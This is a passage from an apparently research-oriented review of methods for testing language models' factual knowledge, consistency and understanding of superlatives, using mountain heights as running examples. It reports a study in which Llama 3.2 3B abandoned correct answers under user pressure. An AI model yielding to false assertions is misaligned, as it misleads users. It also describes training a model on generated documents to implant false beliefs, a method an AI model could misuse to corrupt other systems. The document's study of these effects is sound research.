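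*ADAGE* (2026) uses this kind of count on analogies in several languages. Some of the wrong options are close to the right answer, and others come from unrelated topics. In Arabic, the models chose the close options in 34.4% of their errors and the unrelated ones in 26.9%. The gap was wide for Gemma 3 27B, which has 27 billion parameters. The errors of the smallest Gemma 3, which has 270 million, were spread evenly, as they would be if it were guessing. So the pattern of errors can show partial competence even when the score is low.

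Models sometimes ignore qualifiers outside geography too. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which tests models on Scrum, a method for managing software projects, includes cases in which a strong association seems to have overridden restrictive wording in the question. These cases were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common the error is.

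### How much agreement is a lot?

Another way to go beyond accuracy is to get the same information from a model by two routes and check whether the answers match. In an invented example, a researcher asks a model 100 questions of the form "Which is higher, mountain A or mountain B?", and 70 of its direct answers are right. The researcher also asks for the height of each mountain separately and works out which is higher from the model's figures. Of these implied answers, 90 are right. How often should the direct and implied answers agree?

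There are only two options, so if both answers to a question are wrong, they are the same. The answers therefore agree when both are right or both are wrong. Let x be the number of questions on which both are right:

| | Implied answer right | Implied answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer right | x | 70 − x | 70 |
| Direct answer wrong | 90 − x | x − 60 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

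agreement = x + (x − 60) = 2x − 60

None of the four cells can be negative, so x must be between 60 and 70, and agreement must be between 60% and 80%. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives the general rule behind the upper limit, which is that agreement about which items are right can't exceed 100% minus the gap between the two accuracies.

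If the direct and implied answers were independent, both would be right on 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the questions and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%, so they would agree 66% of the time. Agreement on two thirds of the questions therefore doesn't show that the model usually consults its figures. The problem gets worse as accuracy rises. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of items.

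Geirhos and colleagues correct for this with a standard statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the invented example, 66% agreement gives a κ of 0 and 80% gives 0.41. The model can't score higher than 0.41 because its two accuracies are so different. That difference also shows that the direct answer contradicted the model's own figures on at least 20 of the 100 questions.

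A κ above zero doesn't show that the direct answers come from the figures, because some questions are easier than others. Suppose that half of the pairs are famous mountains, on which 90% of the direct answers and all of the implied answers are right. On the other half, the rates are 50% and 80%, so the overall accuracies are still 70% and 90%. If the two kinds of answer are unrelated within each half, they agree on 90% of the famous pairs and 50% of the obscure ones, or 70% overall. This is higher than the 66% expected from the overall accuracies, but only because both kinds of answer are more accurate for famous mountains. Researchers should therefore calculate chance agreement separately for questions of similar difficulty. They should also do so for questions whose answers are logically linked, such as the highest mountain of North America and of the US.

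κ is also hard to measure precisely with a small test. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) used simulations to estimate how precise the measurement can be. Even with 400 questions, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide. With 100 questions, a researcher could easily mistake noise for a difference between two models.

### The same fact in short and long queries

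A model may also give a fact in one setting and fail to give it in another. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) measures this with a dataset called SLAQ, which covers 600 Wikipedia topics, half popular and half obscure. Each topic has five short questions and one long query that asks for all five facts at once. For the Punic Wars, a model might be asked separately when the first war took place and who the Carthaginian general in the second was, then asked for both in one longer answer. The study tested 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

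They scored each model's alignment, which is the share of facts it got right in both formats or wrong in both, even if the two wrong answers differed. They also calculated a signed alignment score by giving each fact 1 point if the model got it right in both formats, −1 if it got it wrong in both and 0 if it got it right in only one, then averaging the points.

Most models got 30 to 50% of the facts right, and nearly all did better on short questions. Alignment was between 73 and 78% for almost every model, and signed alignment ranged from −0.01 to −0.51. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues treat the negative scores as their most critical finding, because they show that models were more often wrong twice than right twice. But signed alignment adds nothing to the two accuracies:

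signed alignment = short accuracy + long accuracy − 1

A fact the model gets right in both formats adds 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, a fact it gets wrong in both adds −1, and a fact it gets right in only one adds 0. The score is therefore negative whenever the two accuracies average less than 50%.

The researchers also conclude from the narrow range of alignment scores that this level of consistency is intrinsic to modern models and doesn't improve with scale, but SLAQ has no chance baseline. A model with a signed alignment of −0.01 is right about half the time, so chance would give it about 50% alignment. A model at −0.51 is right about a quarter of the time, so chance would give it about 63%. If both models had alignment scores between 73 and 78%, κ would be roughly 0.46 to 0.56 for the more accurate model and 0.27 to 0.41 for the other. The more accurate model would therefore be noticeably more consistent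 after correcting for chance, despite the similar alignment scores.

SLAQ shows that models gave about a quarter of the facts correctly in only one format, usually the short answer. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Some of this drop could be because the first question about a topic tends to be easier. Accuracy also rose to 57% after four right answers in a row and fell to 24% after three wrong ones. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues call this momentum, but a run of right answers is also a sign that the topic is easy.

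The researchers then switched off one component at a time in four small models to find which ones mattered for each answer. When a model got a fact right in both formats, the important components overlapped by 32%, compared with 27% when it got the fact right in only one. Six measures of similarity together predicted with 76% accuracy whether a fact was right in both formats or only one, compared with 50% for guessing. This evidence for a separate internal route is weakened by the fact that the model produces different words in the two formats when only one answer is right, so we would expect some of the components to differ anyway.

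Stronger models also fail to produce facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95 to 98% of the facts in its test. They failed to recall 26 to 34% of the facts when they answered directly, but only 11 to 12% when they could reason first. So if a model answers directly and gets the highest mountain of a small country wrong, it may have stored a height that it failed to retrieve.

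### Does a stable answer show understanding?

Rewording a question can also change whether a model answers it correctly. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that models switched between right and wrong answers to individual questions at rates that sometimes exceeded 23%. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly because the switches in each direction mostly cancelled out. Models often got at least one paraphrase right, which suggests that they had the knowledge, although several attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly.

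Researchers sometimes test for memorisation by rewording questions, since a model that has memorised an answer should do worse when the wording changes. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tried this on 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. GPT-4o scored 59% on the original questions, 68% on paraphrases, and 59% when the questions referred to things indirectly. With so few questions, the rise could be noise, but the results give no sign that GPT-4o depended on the original wording. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model can also memorise a fact in a form that survives rewording.

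This limits what we can learn from the most detailed study of stability. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, asked whether a model's hidden states stay the same when the question changes but the answer doesn't. Their dataset has 4,411 items, of which 2,592 are facts and the rest are mathematics problems. They asked about each item in its original form and with changes to the wording, format, context or language, making 76,766 queries in all. They tested 16 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

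For each query, they took the hidden state at the last word-piece, just before the model began its answer. Changing the language shifts the hidden states for all items in a similar way, so they removed shared shifts of this kind. They then measured how far each item had still moved from its original position, and divided this by the typical distance between two different items of the same type. If d is the result, averaged over the later layers, the stability score is:

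stability = 1 / (1 + d)

A score of 1 means the item didn't move, and 0.5 means it moved by the distance between two different facts. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, averaged only 0.41 on facts.

Shi and colleagues then took the items that a model had answered correctly in their original form and tested it on a type of change they had left out of the stability score. Qwen2.5-7B got 83.8% of these queries right for high-stability items and 66.3% for low-stability ones. A second measure is whether the distances between items of the same type keep their order when the questions change. With this measure the gap was larger, 90.1% against 65.8%. But it gives a single score to all facts of one type, such as people's native languages, so some of the gap may come from comparing easy types with hard ones.

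Adding both stability measures only slightly improved Shi and colleagues' predictions of which answers would fail. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, a method based on Qwen2.5-7B's outputs scored 0.715, and adding the stability measures raised this to 0.733. Larger models were not always more stable. Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters was more accurate than the 14-billion version (81% compared with 78%), but its average stability was lower (0.48 compared with 0.55).

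They also replaced the last hidden state for a changed question with the one for the original question. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the right answer 87% of the time. A hidden state from a different fact of the same type recovered it only 7% of the time. In layers about halfway through the model, the rates were nearly equal, at 38% and 36%.

The late hidden states therefore carry information specific to the answer, and the model uses it. But this information may be little more than the word the model is about to produce. A model that had memorised "Denali" and a model that had worked it out from mountain heights could both have a very stable hidden state just before answering. We can use stability to find fragile answers, but not to determine whether a model represents "highest".

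### What a false correction does

A model's answer also depends on what was said earlier in the conversation. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, started with questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings. They then pressed it to accept a particular false answer, first by contradicting the model, then by asserting the false answer confidently, insisting on it and appealing to authority. When the model gave in, they saved the conversation and continued it in several ways.

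Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, gave in on 300 of the 313 questions that it had answered correctly in both wordings. In a later, more carefully controlled run, the researchers took 46 cases in which it had given in and asked the original question again, changing only the earlier conversation:

| Conversation before the final question | Right answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the pressure and the false answer | 16 |
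| Only the original question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| Only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| Nothing | 41 |

Only the difference between 16 and 42 remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The matching differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models tested did not, so the effect may be particular to Llama. Still, most of Llama's wrong answers can't be due to missing facts, because the same model produced the facts without the pressure.

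If a model being tested on superlatives wrongly says that Vermont is the least populous state and then has to answer ten more questions in the same conversation, its later answers may follow from that mistake. Starting a new conversation for each question avoids this.

### When the test is at fault

Some answers are marked wrong because of a flaw in the answer key. Mintaka's figure of 2,341 miles makes the Missouri the longest US river, but published lengths for the Mississippi range from about 2,300 to 2,350 miles, depending on who measured it and when. A model that answers "the Mississippi" may therefore be comparing lengths correctly but using different figures. A good test would accept both rivers or leave the question out.

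Datasets of facts often contain faulty items. When Dutta and colleagues checked 690 of their test items by hand, only 457 were usable. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, found too many errors in Wikidata, a large public database, to build their main dataset from it. They instead used YAGO, a cleaned-up version of Wikidata that leaves out about 28% of its entries.

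Figures also go out of date. India overtook China as the most populous country in 2023, but in most earlier text it is China. A model that still answers "China" may represent the meaning of "most populous" correctly but have an old population figure. Putting a year in the question helps to distinguish outdated figures from errors of meaning. Changes in the figures matter only if they change the order, which happens less often with mountain heights than with city populations. This is one reason mountains make better test items than cities.

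The sampling temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word-piece, so a model's answer to the same question can vary. Suppose that a model gives "Denali" a probability of 70% and "Mount Saint Elias" 30%. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable option, so the model is right every time. At temperature 1, it is right 70% of the time. An accuracy of 70% could mean that a model always gets the same 70 of 100 questions right, or that it has a 70% chance of getting each question right. Asking each question several times would show which is true. Watson and colleagues ran GPT-4o at temperature 1 on their six paraphrases of each question, so some of the differences between paraphrases may come from sampling rather than wording.

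Temperature 0 doesn't remove all variation either. Dutta and colleagues used it throughout, and when they repeated 276 queries within one run, the answers were identical each time. But Llama 3.2 3B, given the full conversation, answered 7 of 46 questions correctly in an earlier run and 16 in the corrected one, with details of the set-up having changed between the two.

Strict grading can also mark right answers as wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared models on 12 prompt templates and six benchmarks. Under rigid text matching, the ranking of four open models changed a lot from template to template, with an average correlation of 0.31. The correlation was 0.92 when another language model graded the answers by meaning, so much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts came from the grading. Dutta and colleagues saw the same problem on a small scale, where three of eight answers that their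 strict grader had marked wrong for one DeepSeek model were correct but written as full sentences.

El Hamdani and colleagues tried to solve this by restricting what a model can write. Their method, retrieval-constrained decoding, gives the program a list of standard names and blocks any word-piece that would not continue one of them. Asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, a model that can write freely may say "marble", which fails to match the expected "Tuckahoe marble". With the restriction, it has to pick a name from the list. They tested this on 19,137 questions, using F1, a score that rewards both finding the right answers and avoiding wrong ones:

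| How the model answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Writes freely | 20.8% | 32.3% |
| Picks from about 3.6 million names | 29.1% | 35.8% |
| Picks from names that fit the type of question | 33.0% | 46.0% |

El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests underestimate what models know. The middle row is the best evidence for this, because a list of 3.6 million names provides very little information about the answer. For the larger model, that list added only 3.5 points. Most of the improvement came from narrowing the options to suit the question, and part of that gain is help with the answer, since the shorter list rules out many mistakes.

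Restricting the model to a list of answers could spoil a test of superlatives. If a researcher asks for the highest mountain of the US and lets the model pick only from US mountains, the model can't answer "Everest", even if it ignores "of the US". To test the qualifier, the researcher has to include mountains from other countries in the list.

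## Do a model's answers to related questions fit together?

If a model answers superlative questions by comparing heights, its answers should be consistent with each other even when some of its heights are wrong. For example, if it names Denali as the highest mountain of the US, it should also answer that Denali is higher than Mount Whitney. If the model has stored each answer separately, the only reason for its answers to agree is that its training text was mostly consistent.

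True answers are always consistent with each other, so a model that answers every question correctly will pass any consistency test, whether or not it compares anything. These tests are therefore informative mainly where a model makes mistakes, which for strong models means on questions that are unusual or about obscure places.

### Five ties between superlative questions

A model should give the same answer to paraphrases such as "the highest mountain of the US" and "the highest mountain in the US". "The highest American mountain" should usually get that answer too, but "American" can also refer to the Americas, where the highest mountain is Aconcagua in Argentina. A test of paraphrase should avoid ambiguous wordings like this.

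**Comparison.** The highest member of a set is higher than each of the others, so Denali must beat Mount Foraker, Mount Whitney and every other US mountain in a two-way question. The two-way answers must also avoid cycles. If a model puts Foraker above Whitney, Whitney above Rainier and Rainier above Foraker, none of the three can be the highest. (Coin-flipping produces a cycle in only a quarter of such triples, so a low rate of cycles is weak evidence.)

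**Narrowing.** Denali is the highest mountain in North America and lies in the US, so it is also the highest in the US.

Apart from Denali, the highest mountain of the US is Mount Saint Elias, so a model should give the same answer for "the second-highest mountain of the US" and "the highest mountain of the US apart from Denali". These questions also test whether the model keeps track of the qualifier "of the US", because the highest mountain of North America apart from Denali is Mount Logan, in Canada.

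**Reversal.** The highest point of Alabama is Cheaha Mountain, so the state whose highest point is Cheaha Mountain is Alabama. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a sentence doesn't always produce a valid reversal. "Denali is the highest mountain of which place?" has at least three right answers (Alaska, the US and North America), but only one if "place" is changed to "state".

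### A small test battery

A researcher could turn these ties into a short test on North American mountains:

| Tie | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Ask for the highest mountain of the US in four wordings | Share of the six pairs of answers that match |
| Comparison | Ask whether the model's winner is higher than each of ten other US mountains, naming each mountain first once | Share of the 20 answers that favour the model's own winner |
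| Narrowing | Ask for the highest mountain of ten groups of whole states, such as New England, then for the highest mountain of the state that contains the winner | Share of the ten groups whose winner also wins its state |
| Removal | For the US and ten states, ask for the second-highest mountain and for the highest apart from the model's winner | Share of the 11 pairs of answers that match |
| Reversal | Ask for the highest point of each state, then ask which state has that highest point | Share of the 50 states that the model returns to |

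Each follow-up question uses the model's own earlier answer, even if that answer is wrong. If the model names Mount Rainier as the highest mountain of the US, the comparison questions should be about Rainier. The US government renamed Denali "Mount McKinley" in 2025, so the grader should treat the two names as the same answer.

A model could do well on most of these ties by always giving the same answer. If it answered "Denali" whenever it had to name a mountain, it would score 100% on every tie except reversal, where it could return to only one of the 50 states. Its average over the five scores would still be about 80%, so researchers should report each score separately. They should also check that the mountain named for New England is in New England, and that the answer to a removal question isn't the mountain the question excluded. Questions whose answers should change, such as "Which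 is lower?", would also reveal this behavior.

### Which failures could a missing fact cause?

If a model answers every question from one list of heights and locations, its answers will be consistent with each other even if the list contains a wrong height or omits a mountain entirely. If the list puts Mount Rainier at 4,500 m, the model will name Rainier as the highest mountain of the contiguous US and answer that Rainier is higher than Whitney. Both answers are wrong, but they are consistent. If Mount Saint Elias is missing from the list, the model will name Mount Foraker both as the second-highest US mountain and as the highest apart from Denali.

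A model may give inconsistent answers because it lacks a fact and guesses. If it hasn't learned the height of Saint Elias, it might give 5,500 m in one answer and 4,000 m in the next. It could also fail on narrowing because it hasn't learned which state a mountain is in. To reduce both problems, the researcher can first ask the model for each mountain's height and location several times, and keep only the mountains for which its answers are stable.

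This doesn't rule out failures of recall, since a model can recall a height when asked for it directly but fail to recall it while answering another question. The cleanest check is to put the heights and locations in the prompt. If the model still contradicts itself, a failure to recall them can't be the cause.

If a model passes the battery of tests, its answers follow some stable order, but that order could be based on fame rather than height. Consistency tests therefore need to include mountains like Saint Elias, which is high but not famous.

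### Paraphrases and opposites

Early language models often changed their answers even when a question was only reworded. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT and similar models from 2018 and 2019 on ParaRel, a dataset of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. The models filled in the blank in pairs of sentences such as "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" and "Seinfeld premiered on ___", choosing from a list of possible answers. The most consistent model, BERT-large, gave the same answer to two paraphrases 61% of the time. It got 48% of the facts right in the standard wording, but got only 30% right in every wording.

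Some of this inconsistency comes from facts the model doesn't know. BERT-large's answers to two paraphrases matched 65% of the time when it got the fact right in at least one wording, and 48% of the time otherwise. But 65% is low for facts the model could produce. Elazar and colleagues' baseline, which always guessed the most common answer for each relation, was perfectly consistent but got only 23% of the facts right.

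Newer models have trouble with harder rewordings. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) tests models on reasoning problems and logically equivalent versions of them. The models' answers changed for 21 to 38% of the problems, about 20 percentage points more than random variation between runs would produce. Prompts meant to help had limited and inconsistent effects. Recognising that two logical forms are equivalent is usually harder than seeing that "of the US" and "in the US" mean the same, so models should do better on the paraphrases in the battery.

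In *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, Asai and Hajishirzi (2020) tested comparison questions, which are closer to superlatives. They changed questions so that the answer should switch, for example by replacing "more" with "less". In one example, the text describes one man as a film director, actor and screenwriter, and another as a film director. RoBERTa, a model from 2019, gave the same name both when asked who had more scope of profession and when asked who had less.

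RoBERTa gave inconsistent answers to related comparison questions from the HotpotQA dataset 65% of the time, although it scored 75.5 out of 100 on the ordinary questions. The text it was given contained the facts, so missing knowledge can't explain the failure. RoBERTa often seems to have ignored the word that gave the direction of the comparison.

When Asai and Hajishirzi added 3,538 reversed questions to the training data, violations fell to 6% and the score on ordinary questions rose to 78. This is a large improvement, but the model may only have learned to give the other name whenever a question contains "less" or "not". That works only when there are two options. A model that has named the most populous state can't find the least populous one this way, so superlatives are a better test of whether it uses the scale. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing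 the Shortcut*, asked newer models for both the higher and the lower of two mountains, and found that the order of the names affected the answers.

### The reversal curse

In the best-known failure of consistency, a model learns a fact in one order but can't recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, always with the name and the description in the same order. When the training text gave the description first, the model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For facts with the name first, the figures were 50% in the trained direction and 0% in reverse. In that reverse test, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than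 a random one.

A similar gap appeared for real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of a celebrity 79% of the time. When given a parent it had named correctly, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name him when asked who her son was. GPT-4's training data isn't public, so this experiment is less conclusive than the first.

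Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact when the fact was in the prompt. The failure to reverse facts therefore comes from what the model learns from a sentence during training, rather than from how it interprets the sentence when answering, so it doesn't show that models misunderstand "is".

Later work mostly supports this explanation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that, with controlled training data, forward and reverse accuracy became nearly equal once the data included facts in both orders. The study attributes the failure to left-to-right training rather than to a poor grasp of inverse relations. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified transformer, training on the forward relation alone leaves the weights that would store the reverse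 relation at zero, so the model does not favor the right answer.

More training text doesn't automatically solve the problem, because rare facts may appear in only one order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. This greatly improved the models' performance on reversed questions.

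A model that answers correctly both from A to B and from B to A may still have stored two separate facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models whose training methods had reduced the reversal curse. They found little evidence of a single representation that served both directions, and their measurements fitted a separate entry for each direction better. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) offers a compatible explanation, in which models represent the same thing differently depending on its role in a sentence and mix up the representations of different things.

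The gap is much smaller in recent models but hasn't disappeared. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones. On multiple-choice versions, models did no worse with reversed questions, which suggests that they had the facts but couldn't always recall them. Reasoning before answering especially helped with reversed questions.

For superlatives, the direction in which a model stores a fact matters because an article about a mountain usually begins with its name, as in "Cheaha Mountain is the highest point in Alabama". The question "What is the highest point in Alabama?" gives the description and asks for the name. A model trained on the fact only in the first order might fail to recall the answer, but it could still work it out by comparing the heights of Alabama's mountains, if it had stored them. A right answer from such a model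 would be good evidence of comparison, but it is hard to establish that a training set contains a fact in only one order.

The reversed question is less useful for testing superlatives. A model can answer "Which state has Cheaha Mountain as its highest point?" using only the fact that Cheaha Mountain is in Alabama, without using the word "highest". A low score on reversed questions suggests that the model stores facts in one direction, but a high score is only weak evidence that it represents the meaning of superlatives.

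### The same fact with the names swapped

Models can also fail to recognise a fact when both names are in the question. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) asked models yes-or-no questions about symmetric relations, such as whether one person is married to another. Swapping the names in such a question doesn't change the correct answer.

They used OLMo2-32B, an open model, and estimated how often each name occurred in an 11-terabyte collection of training text. They compared pairs in which one name appeared at least 100,000 times and the other at most 1,000 times. For about 1,000 such married couples, the model recognised 71% of the marriages when the famous person came first and 45% when the obscure person did. For siblings, the figures were 79% and 68%. When both names were common, the order made no significant difference.

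The study used only true facts, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from knowledge. A model that tended to answer "yes" whenever a famous name came first would show the same pattern. Adding false pairs, such as a famous person and someone else's spouse, would separate the two explanations.

The geography results were different. When two places shared a border and one of them was very obscure, the model recognised only 14 to 15% of the borders, whichever place the question named first. Its answers were consistent mainly because they were almost always "no".

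The equivalent test for mountains is to ask "Is Denali higher than Mount Foraker?" and "Is Mount Foraker lower than Denali?" Both questions contain the same two names, and answering either one requires the same two heights. If a model answers yes only when Denali comes first, it is relying at least partly on the order of the names.

### Does changing a fact change the answers that depend on it?

A stronger test is to change one fact stored in a model and see which other answers change. If the model works out the highest mountain in the US by comparing stored heights, raising another US mountain's stored height above Denali's should change the answer. If the model stores the answer "Denali" separately from the heights, the answer should stay the same.

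Researchers call such changes knowledge editing. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a test of whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it. For example, if an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should also name Prince as that person's sibling. Cohen, Biran and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and follow-up questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

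The methods that edited a model's parameters averaged between 38 and 66% on these tests. With one such method, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model drew the right logical conclusions from edits about popular subjects only 22% of the time. When the researchers put the new fact in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that", without changing the parameters, the figure was 57%. After parameter edits, LLaMA gave the old answer in only about a fifth of its errors. More often, it gave no definite answer or an unrelated one, so many of the failures may be damage from the edit rather than evidence about how the model had stored its facts.

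The closest test of superlatives comes from Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Propagation and Pitfalls*. Their dataset, ReCoE, has 1,172 superlative questions, such as "What is the largest city in the province of British Columbia, Canada?" For each one, they took facts about the right answer and about a rival, and swapped the two names. They then taught a model the swapped facts and checked whether its answer changed from the original to the rival. These are the results for superlatives when the model answered without writing out its reasoning:

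| How the model got the new facts | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 33 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 50.3% | 59.9% | 82.4% |
| Further training on the facts | 0.6% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Direct edit to the parameters (MEMIT) | 0.0% | 0.4% | not tested |

When the retrained models wrote out their reasoning on superlative questions, it supported their final answer about 85% of the time, only slightly less than before. But the facts in that reasoning usually didn't match the new ones. The models could still get from facts to a superlative, but they didn't recall the facts they had just learned, so they hadn't necessarily stored their superlative answers separately from the supporting facts. The direct edits did more damage, leaving less than 10% of the models' reasoning on superlatives coherent.

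Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, put new facts into short stories and trained models on questions that required combining them with older facts. After this training, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 70.5% on ReCoE's superlatives when it answered without reasoning, compared with 10 to 23% after standard editing or ordinary further training. Some of the improvement could come from training questions that resemble the test questions, but the result shows that the near-zero scores from 2024 were largely due to the editing methods.

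ReCoE also changes several facts at once, and some of them may come close to stating the answer. Another dataset, in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024), directly edits the model's answer to a superlative question. Llama 3 8B had named the wrong mountain as the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago, so the edit changed its answer to the right one, El Cerro del Aripo. Follow-up questions then checked whether the edit held when the question was reworded or reversed. Neither the edit nor the questions involve any heights, so they treat "highest point" as a stored label.

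No one seems to have published an experiment in which they change what a model has learned about a single height or population and then ask it the superlative question again. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, describe a method that could allow this. They generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated a false claim as true, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes are usually baked at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They then asked the model for smart oven code, safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.

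Models trained in this way usually gave answers that fitted the false claim, even to questions several steps removed from it. They also mostly kept to the claim when another model argued against it. The main exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Editing the parameters directly was much less effective than training.

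These results show that new information can change a model's answers to related questions, but the model may not have inferred those answers itself, because the descriptions used to generate the documents included some of the claim's implications. A test of superlatives would need documents that give a mountain's new height without calling the mountain the highest or comparing it with Denali.

Mount Foraker, at 5,304 m, would be a good mountain to change. A researcher could train three copies of a model on equal numbers of documents about it, each with a different height:

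| Height given for Foraker | Highest in the US | Second-highest in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 5,304 m (true) | Denali | Mount Saint Elias |
| 5,800 m | Denali | Mount Foraker |
| 6,500 m | Mount Foraker | Denali |

All three copies would be shown the name "Mount Foraker" equally often, so fame alone could not produce this pattern. Every copy should give the same answer for the highest mountain of the contiguous US, because Foraker is in Alaska. If the answers matched the predictions in the table, that would be strong evidence that the model was comparing heights. If they didn't, the researcher would need to check that the model could recall the new height before drawing any conclusion.

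### People are inconsistent too

A defender of language models can reply that people also contradict themselves. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) gives examples of people departing from formal logic, such as reading "if" as "if and only if". Someone who makes this mistake with narrowing might conclude that Mount Whitney is the highest mountain of the US because it is the highest in California. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compares models that recall a fact only after reasoning to people who have a fact on the tip of their tongue but can't recall it until they make an effort.

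Perfect consistency is too strict a test, because people who understand "highest" also make mistakes. They may forget Mount Saint Elias, or recognise a mountain's name without remembering which state it is in. Someone who has just read that Mount Foraker is 6,500 m high might still answer "Denali" out of habit. Similar lapses don't show that a model lacks the meaning of "highest".

The reply doesn't apply to contradictions that remain when the heights are in the prompt. An adult who reads the heights of five mountains and names the same one as both the highest and the lowest has either misread the question or not understood it. Elazar and colleagues found contradictory predictions across paraphrases and write that people rarely make them, but they don't measure how often people do.

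People can also usually fix a contradiction once they notice it. A researcher could test whether a model can too by showing it two of its own conflicting answers, without hinting at which is wrong, and asking it to use the heights to choose between them. A model that understands "highest" should choose the answer that fits the heights it gives, and its answers to the other questions in the battery should then agree with that choice.

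## Do models use the figures they know when they compare things?

Lehmann and colleagues found that open models often contradict their own figures when they compare things. For example, a model might give the height of Mount Saint Elias as 5,489 m and the height of Mount Rainier as 4,392 m, but answer "Mount Rainier" when asked which is higher. Both figures are right, so a missing fact can't explain the mistake.

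### Direct and implied answers

Lehmann and colleagues took ten kinds of figure from Wikidata: the heights of mountains and buildings, the lengths of rivers, the populations of cities and countries, the capacities of stadiums, the enrolments of universities, atomic numbers, the heat of chilli peppers, and people's social media followers. Most categories had about 1,000 items, chosen for their fame, but there were only 196 countries, 118 elements and 45 peppers. The researchers paired each item with one random item from the top half of its category and one from the bottom half, which gave a mix of close and easy comparisons.

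Ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters answered 12 prompts about each pair. Three wordings asked for the higher item and three for the lower one, and each wording appeared with the names in both orders. The researchers also asked for each item's figure on its own, in three wordings, and kept the answer in which the model was most confident. They then calculated three scores:

| Score | What it measures |
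|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of direct answers that are right |
| Numerical accuracy | Share of implied answers that are right |
| Internal consistency | Share of direct answers that match the implied answer |

The answers implied by the models' own figures were consistently much more accurate than their direct answers. This was true even of the smallest models, whose direct answers were barely better than chance.

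Larger models gave better direct answers, but not always because they had better figures. The figures from Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B implied more accurate answers than those from some much larger models, but the two smaller models did worse when asked to compare directly.

The grading may explain some of this. When a response contained several numbers, the grading program used the one closest to the truth, which favours the implied answers. It also dropped pairs for which a model gave no usable answer. Llama 3 8B gave no usable figure about 11% of the time on average, and 48% in its worst category, so its high numerical accuracy may come partly from an easier set of pairs. But dropping pairs can't explain the gap between its direct and implied answers, because both scores use the same pairs.

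Most models were also less accurate when asked for the lower item than when asked for the higher one, although both questions depend on the same two figures. The difference was negligible for Qwen3-32B.

### Order, fame and word association

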